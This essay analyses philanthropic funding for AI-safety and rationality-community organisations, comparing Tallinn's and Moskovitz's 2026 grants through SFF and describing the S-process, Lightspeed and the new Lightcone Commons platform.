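Habryka wanted Lightspeed to end what he called "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will fund a project first. The application was meant to take an hour or two, and applicants who needed money urgently could get an answer within 14 days. About five evaluators valued the projects in much the same way as SFF's recommenders.

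The software worked out what each evaluator would fund alone, then removed the overlaps. If four evaluators had each given the same project $1,000, it returned $750 to each of them, so the project still received $1,000 in total. The refunds went to the evaluators' next choices, and the software repeated these steps until almost nothing was left to refund. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million, nearly twice its planned budget.

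Habryka complained in the 2024 appeal that Lightcone's funders other than SFF had been "less enthusiastic" about this kind of work than about its other projects. He didn't name Open Philanthropy there, but it was one of only two large funders the remark could describe. Being less enthusiastic also doesn't mean that a funder discouraged him from doing the work.

Open Philanthropy had a reasonable case for letting someone else pay for the software. Tallinn was the main donor behind both SFF and Lightspeed, so he gained most directly from improving it and was the natural person to fund it. Open Philanthropy chose its grants through its own staff and had no use for the S-process.

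The case for wider support is that better grantmaking benefits the whole field. By late 2024 donors had used the software to distribute over $100 million. Habryka's best guess was that it had roughly doubled the good this money did, and he was more confident that it had increased it by at least 20 to 30%. Even a 20% gain would be worth $20 million, several times Lightcone's annual budget. But he published no calculation for either figure, and he was judging his own product.

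Habryka's involvement in grantmaking also kept Lightcone from applying to other funders. He felt uncomfortable applying to Lightspeed while he ran it. Because he helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, Lightcone had never applied to that fund or, before 2025, to the EA Infrastructure Fund. In 2025 Lightcone did little work on funding tools, mostly because it couldn't pay for it. *Lightcone Commons* charges donors a 3% fee to pay for this work.

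### Moskovitz's money in 2026

In 2026 SFF recommended more for Lightcone than it had in any earlier round. It lists the funders as Tallinn and Moskovitz, and the amounts as $178,000 plus $493,000 (marked with a double dagger) and $3,011,000. The amounts follow the order of the names, so the first two are Tallinn's and the $3,011,000 is Moskovitz's. The rest of the round's list supports this reading, because the dagger often appears where Tallinn is the only funder and never appears beside the last amount where there are two funders.

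The dagger marks a matching pledge, so the $493,000 is conditional. The rest of the FTX advance should reduce only Tallinn's share, since the agreement concerned his donations.

Moskovitz's contribution was larger than Open Philanthropy's two 2023 grants combined, and it was the largest amount SFF listed for him in the round. Lightcone had said it needed $2 million for 2026, so the contribution would cover about a year and a half at that rate. Tallinn's contribution was about half of what it had been in 2025, so some of Moskovitz's money may have replaced Tallinn's.

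It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving can recommend grants to Lightcone again. In December 2025 Habryka wrote that Coefficient Giving still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist", which he blamed on its funders' political and reputational concerns. Berger's update two months earlier had not settled the question. Moskovitz's 2026 contribution makes a complete ban seem less likely. But the money came through SFF, whose recommenders had evaluated Lightcone, and Moskovitz may be willing to support Lightcone that way even if Good Ventures still won't consider Coefficient Giving's recommendations to fund it.

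## Grants that one funder made and the other did not, and the shared round of 2026

Before 2026, Tallinn's money and Moskovitz's mostly went out through separate organizations, each with a public list of grants. Comparing the lists can suggest where the two sources differed, but a grant's absence from one list does not show that the funder refused it. The lists do not include rejected applications, and an organization may be missing because it never applied, already had enough money or received its grant through another charity.

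### Separate records before 2026

The differences are easiest to interpret where someone has described the other funder's position. For example, Good Ventures supported Wild Animal Initiative until the withdrawal, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists no grant to it in any round since late 2021. SFF's stated purpose is the survival and flourishing of "sentient life", which seems to include wild animals, but Wild Animal Initiative may not have applied, and by November 2024 it had the Navigation Fund's support.

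Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy could not fund MIRI, but SFF recommended $54,000 for it in 2024 and $1.6 million in 2025. Rethink Priorities received money from both sources. After Good Ventures stopped funding some of the group's work, SFF recommended $99,000 for it in 2024 and $194,000 in 2025. The 2025 money was for its AI strategy team and a team that studies how to compare causes, so it did not directly replace the lost funding for work on insects and shrimp.

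SFF has also backed several groups that try to influence public opinion or policy on AI. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Palisade Research demonstrates dangerous behavior in AI models, the AI Policy Institute polls Americans about AI, and PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. The Foundation for American Innovation is a right-of-center think tank. The table compares SFF's support for these groups with its support for two research groups, FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and for METR, which tests what AI models can do without human help. It covers only the rounds open to applications and counts matching pledges in full.

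| Organization | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, Tallinn | 2026, Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | – | $505,000 | $2,035,000 | $1,305,000 | – |
| AI Policy Institute | – | $142,000 | $1,635,000 | – | – |
| Palisade Research | $370,000 | $586,000 | $1,133,000 | $482,000 | $1,360,000 |
| PauseAI Global | – | – | – | $1,017,000 | $480,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $189,000 | $518,000 | $777,000 | $254,000 | $785,000 |
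| METR | $3,247,000 | $204,000 | $548,000 | $2,201,000 | – |
| GovAI | $121,000 | – | $756,000 | $826,000 | – |
| FAR AI | $3,555,000 | $383,000 | $919,000 | $104,000 | $771,000 |

(METR's 2023 grant went to the team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR.)

Even within SFF's own record, the amounts vary so much from year to year that a year without a grant means little. SFF lists a grant to GovAI in 2023, none in 2024, and a larger one in 2025. Its support for METR fell by more than 90% between 2023 and 2024 and had recovered two thirds of the drop by 2026.

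SFF describes nearly all of these grants as "general support", without giving the recommenders' reasons, but its 2025 breakdown by panel shows where each group's support came from. The AI Futures Project got $1,530,000 of its $2,035,000 from the Main Track. The AI Policy Institute got all but $93,000 of its recommendation from the Main and Freedom Tracks. GovAI got nothing from the Main Track. More than half of its money came through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, and most of the rest came from the Fairness Track, a third panel. This suggests many recommenders thought fairly well of GovAI but few put it near the top of their own lists.

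### The 2026 Main Round

In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's Main Round, so the same applicants could receive money from either man. SFF had estimated that the Main Round would distribute $14 million to $28 million, and that all its 2026 rounds together, including three on special themes, would distribute $20 million to $40 million. The Main Round alone distributed $63.64 million.

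SFF usually gives more than it estimates. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists a total of $21 million for the first round of 2023, against an estimate of $10 million, and $19.86 million for the main 2024 round, against an estimate of $5 million to $15 million. Tallinn's part of the 2026 round alone would have exceeded the estimate, but most of the excess came from Moskovitz's money.

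Read in the order of the funders' names, SFF's listed amounts give these totals:

| | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional grants | $25.1 million | $29.0 million |
| Matching pledges | $9.0 million | none |
| Total | $34.1 million | $29.0 million |
| Entries funded, of 115 | 115 | 70 |

The two totals add up to $63.1 million, about half a million less than SFF announced. In 2025 a gap of similar size came from speculation grants that were larger than the round's final recommendations, and this may have happened again.

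Moskovitz supplied 46% of the listed money and more than half of the unconditional money. His contribution seems to have added to Tallinn's, since Tallinn gave almost the same total as in 2025, when he funded the round alone. Tallinn might have given more if Moskovitz had not taken part. But Tallinn had other plans for his money in 2026, including at least $5 million for a prize to encourage leading AI companies to inspect each other's security.

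No entry lists Moskovitz alone. Moskovitz gave more in 46 of the 70 cases where both men contributed, sometimes by a wide margin. Dovetail, a research group, received $1,000,000 from him and $19,000 from Tallinn. Oath Technologies, by contrast, received $2,732,000 from Tallinn and $243,000 from Moskovitz.

Some of Tallinn's small contributions may be speculation grants made earlier with his money. For instance, the only unconditional money FAR AI received in 2025 was its $200,000 speculation grant. If so, Tallinn's name beside all 115 entries is weaker evidence of agreement between the two men than it appears.

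### What the split can show

Moskovitz gave the Foundation for American Innovation three times as much as Tallinn did, so he does not refuse all right-of-center AI policy work. The grant is consistent with Good Ventures' statement in October 2025 that it would consider more work of this kind. Tallinn gave $295,000 to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and Moskovitz gave it nothing, but a single omission is weak evidence of a political objection.

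Moskovitz is listed for $480,000 to PauseAI, which organizes protests against AI companies. That grant is harder to reconcile with the idea that he mainly wants to avoid controversy. He is also listed for $25,000 toward an account of Leverage Research, a controversial Bay Area research group. Another $674,000 was for AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program, and MIRI is the receiving charity for both. Lightcone's grant was the largest of all. A donor who still wanted no association with the rationality community would have had reason to object to several of these grants.

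Moskovitz may not have chosen these organizations himself, since SFF's funders can defer to the recommenders. His money for PauseAI may show only that he trusted someone who liked PauseAI. If he could adjust the final amounts, as Tallinn could in 2025, he at least let the grant stand, which is some evidence that he tolerated it, though not that he was enthusiastic about it.

Moskovitz's absence from other entries is even more ambiguous. METR, GovAI and the AI Futures Project received money only from Tallinn. Moskovitz may have left out groups that he already supports through Coefficient Giving. Outside support alone could not explain this, though, because it should reduce both men's contributions. Tallinn's $2.2 million for METR, nearly two thirds of it as a matching pledge, shows that at least some recommenders thought METR could use a good deal more money.

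So something specific to Moskovitz's part of the round must explain his absence. He may have asked SFF to skip groups he funds elsewhere, trusted recommenders who ranked METR lower, or removed a grant himself. These explanations would suggest very different things about how he regards the organizations, but SFF's list does not include either man's instructions.

### Whose money it was

SFF lists Moskovitz by name and does not say whether the money was his own or came from Good Ventures. It has listed other funders by institution, such as the Future of Life Institute in 2023 and the Casey and Family Foundation in 2021, which makes it somewhat more likely that the money was his own. But people in the field also use Moskovitz's name for the foundation's money. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka wrote that Coefficient Giving had facilitated over a billion dollars of Moskovitz's grants, most of which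 would have come from Good Ventures.

Where the money came from affects how much we can learn from the 2026 round about the 2024 withdrawal. If it came from Good Ventures, the foundation has in practice resumed funding parts of the rationality community. If it came from Moskovitz personally, Good Ventures could still refuse to consider the same grants when Coefficient Giving's staff recommend them.

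### Too many applications

The round put SFF's recommenders under strain. More than 200 applications remained after the first filter, and SFF expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours on the whole process. Dividing that time evenly among the applications would allow about nine minutes for each, with no time left for meetings. Some recommenders spent much longer.

The expected workload was somewhat more manageable than this makes it sound. A commenter speaking for SFF under Habryka's announcement explained that recommenders have to skim all the applications but are not asked to examine each one in depth. Habryka believed that at least one recommender investigates each application. SFF also added several AI tools in 2026, including one that suggests how recommenders could improve their notes.

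Even so, a recommender with so little time will find familiar groups easier to assess, which adds to the advantage of well-connected applicants. The shortage of time also makes the round's larger budget harder to use well. SFF's parent company is hiring to expand its software and evaluation process.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 with much the same method as SFF but fewer demands on evaluators, who can stick to subjects they know and don't have to attend meetings. He still expected them to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours each round. Rounds are planned for every three months, so evaluators can update their earlier work instead of starting over.

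Lightcone Commons also drops SFF's special tracks and its use of speculation grants as a filter. Habryka first described such a grant as a requirement, then softened his wording when the commenter from SFF pointed out the exceptions. He said he still would not feel comfortable telling applicants that it was "optional in any meaningful way". He had also criticized SFF for making recommenders use a fixed rubric for AI assistance. The commenter thought he meant a checklist for improving notes, which was a suggestion and not a rule.

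Lightcone Commons also drops SFF's automatic boost for applicants who accept matching pledges and leaves evaluators to judge whether a pledge will attract outside money. A commenter who had received such a pledge from SFF welcomed the change because much of the matching money would have arrived anyway. The commenter also thought it would be odd for a grant from Coefficient Giving to count as the match for Moskovitz's own money.

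In 22 entries from SFF's 2026 round, a grant from Moskovitz appears beside a matching pledge from Tallinn. Tallinn's pledges in these entries total $4.5 million. SFF's list does not show whether Moskovitz's money counts toward the match. If it does, it could release much of Tallinn's money without any new donors; otherwise, the organizations still have to raise matching money elsewhere.

Donors pay a 3% fee to the platform and 2% to the evaluators they follow, so $5 million in grants would cost $250,000 in fees before any discount for large donors. Paying evaluators this way should attract capable people and reward them for explaining their choices. It also gives them a financial reason to court donors, because their pay rises with the amount they direct.

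Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders together giving as much, and Moskovitz tentatively planned to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors planned to give at least $5 million in total. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which also focuses on AI risk, planned to give about $2 million each, and two individuals about $300,000 in total. Without Moskovitz, the other funders planned to give a minimum of about $9.3 million, just short of Tallinn's condition, so Moskovitz's $5 million may have secured Tallinn's $10 million as well.

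The platform could reduce the attention that each new area required, one of the burdens Moskovitz described in 2024. Habryka estimates that a funder needs about ten hours to decide which evaluators to trust, compared with about 50 to choose organizations directly. Funders can also read almost all the evaluations before they commit any money.

The shared round does less to address Moskovitz's feeling of responsibility for what his money supports. No funder or evaluator can veto another's grants, so he may share a platform with donors whose choices he dislikes. He pays only for grants that he or the evaluators he follows have chosen, but critics have blamed him for other people's decisions before. Lightcone Commons complains on its website that funders often police their grantees' associations and reputations because they care more about good publicity than about impact. Moskovitz objected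 to a similar charge in 2024.

The new platform has more funders than SFF, but its evaluators come from much the same circle. Nate Soares and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, both SFF recommenders in 2025, signed up for the first round. So did Yudkowsky, Habryka and Caleb Parikh, who runs the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund. New evaluators need either an invitation from Habryka or a funder who brings them in. The second route could matter most for Moskovitz, who could use his own evaluators and still share costs with Tallinn.

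Habryka advised applicants to read Moskovitz's most recent essay on his giving and look at Coefficient Giving's published grants to understand what Moskovitz might support. Lightcone Commons has since settled the first round's grants. Moskovitz tentatively planned to give $10 million over the platform's first year if the first round went well.
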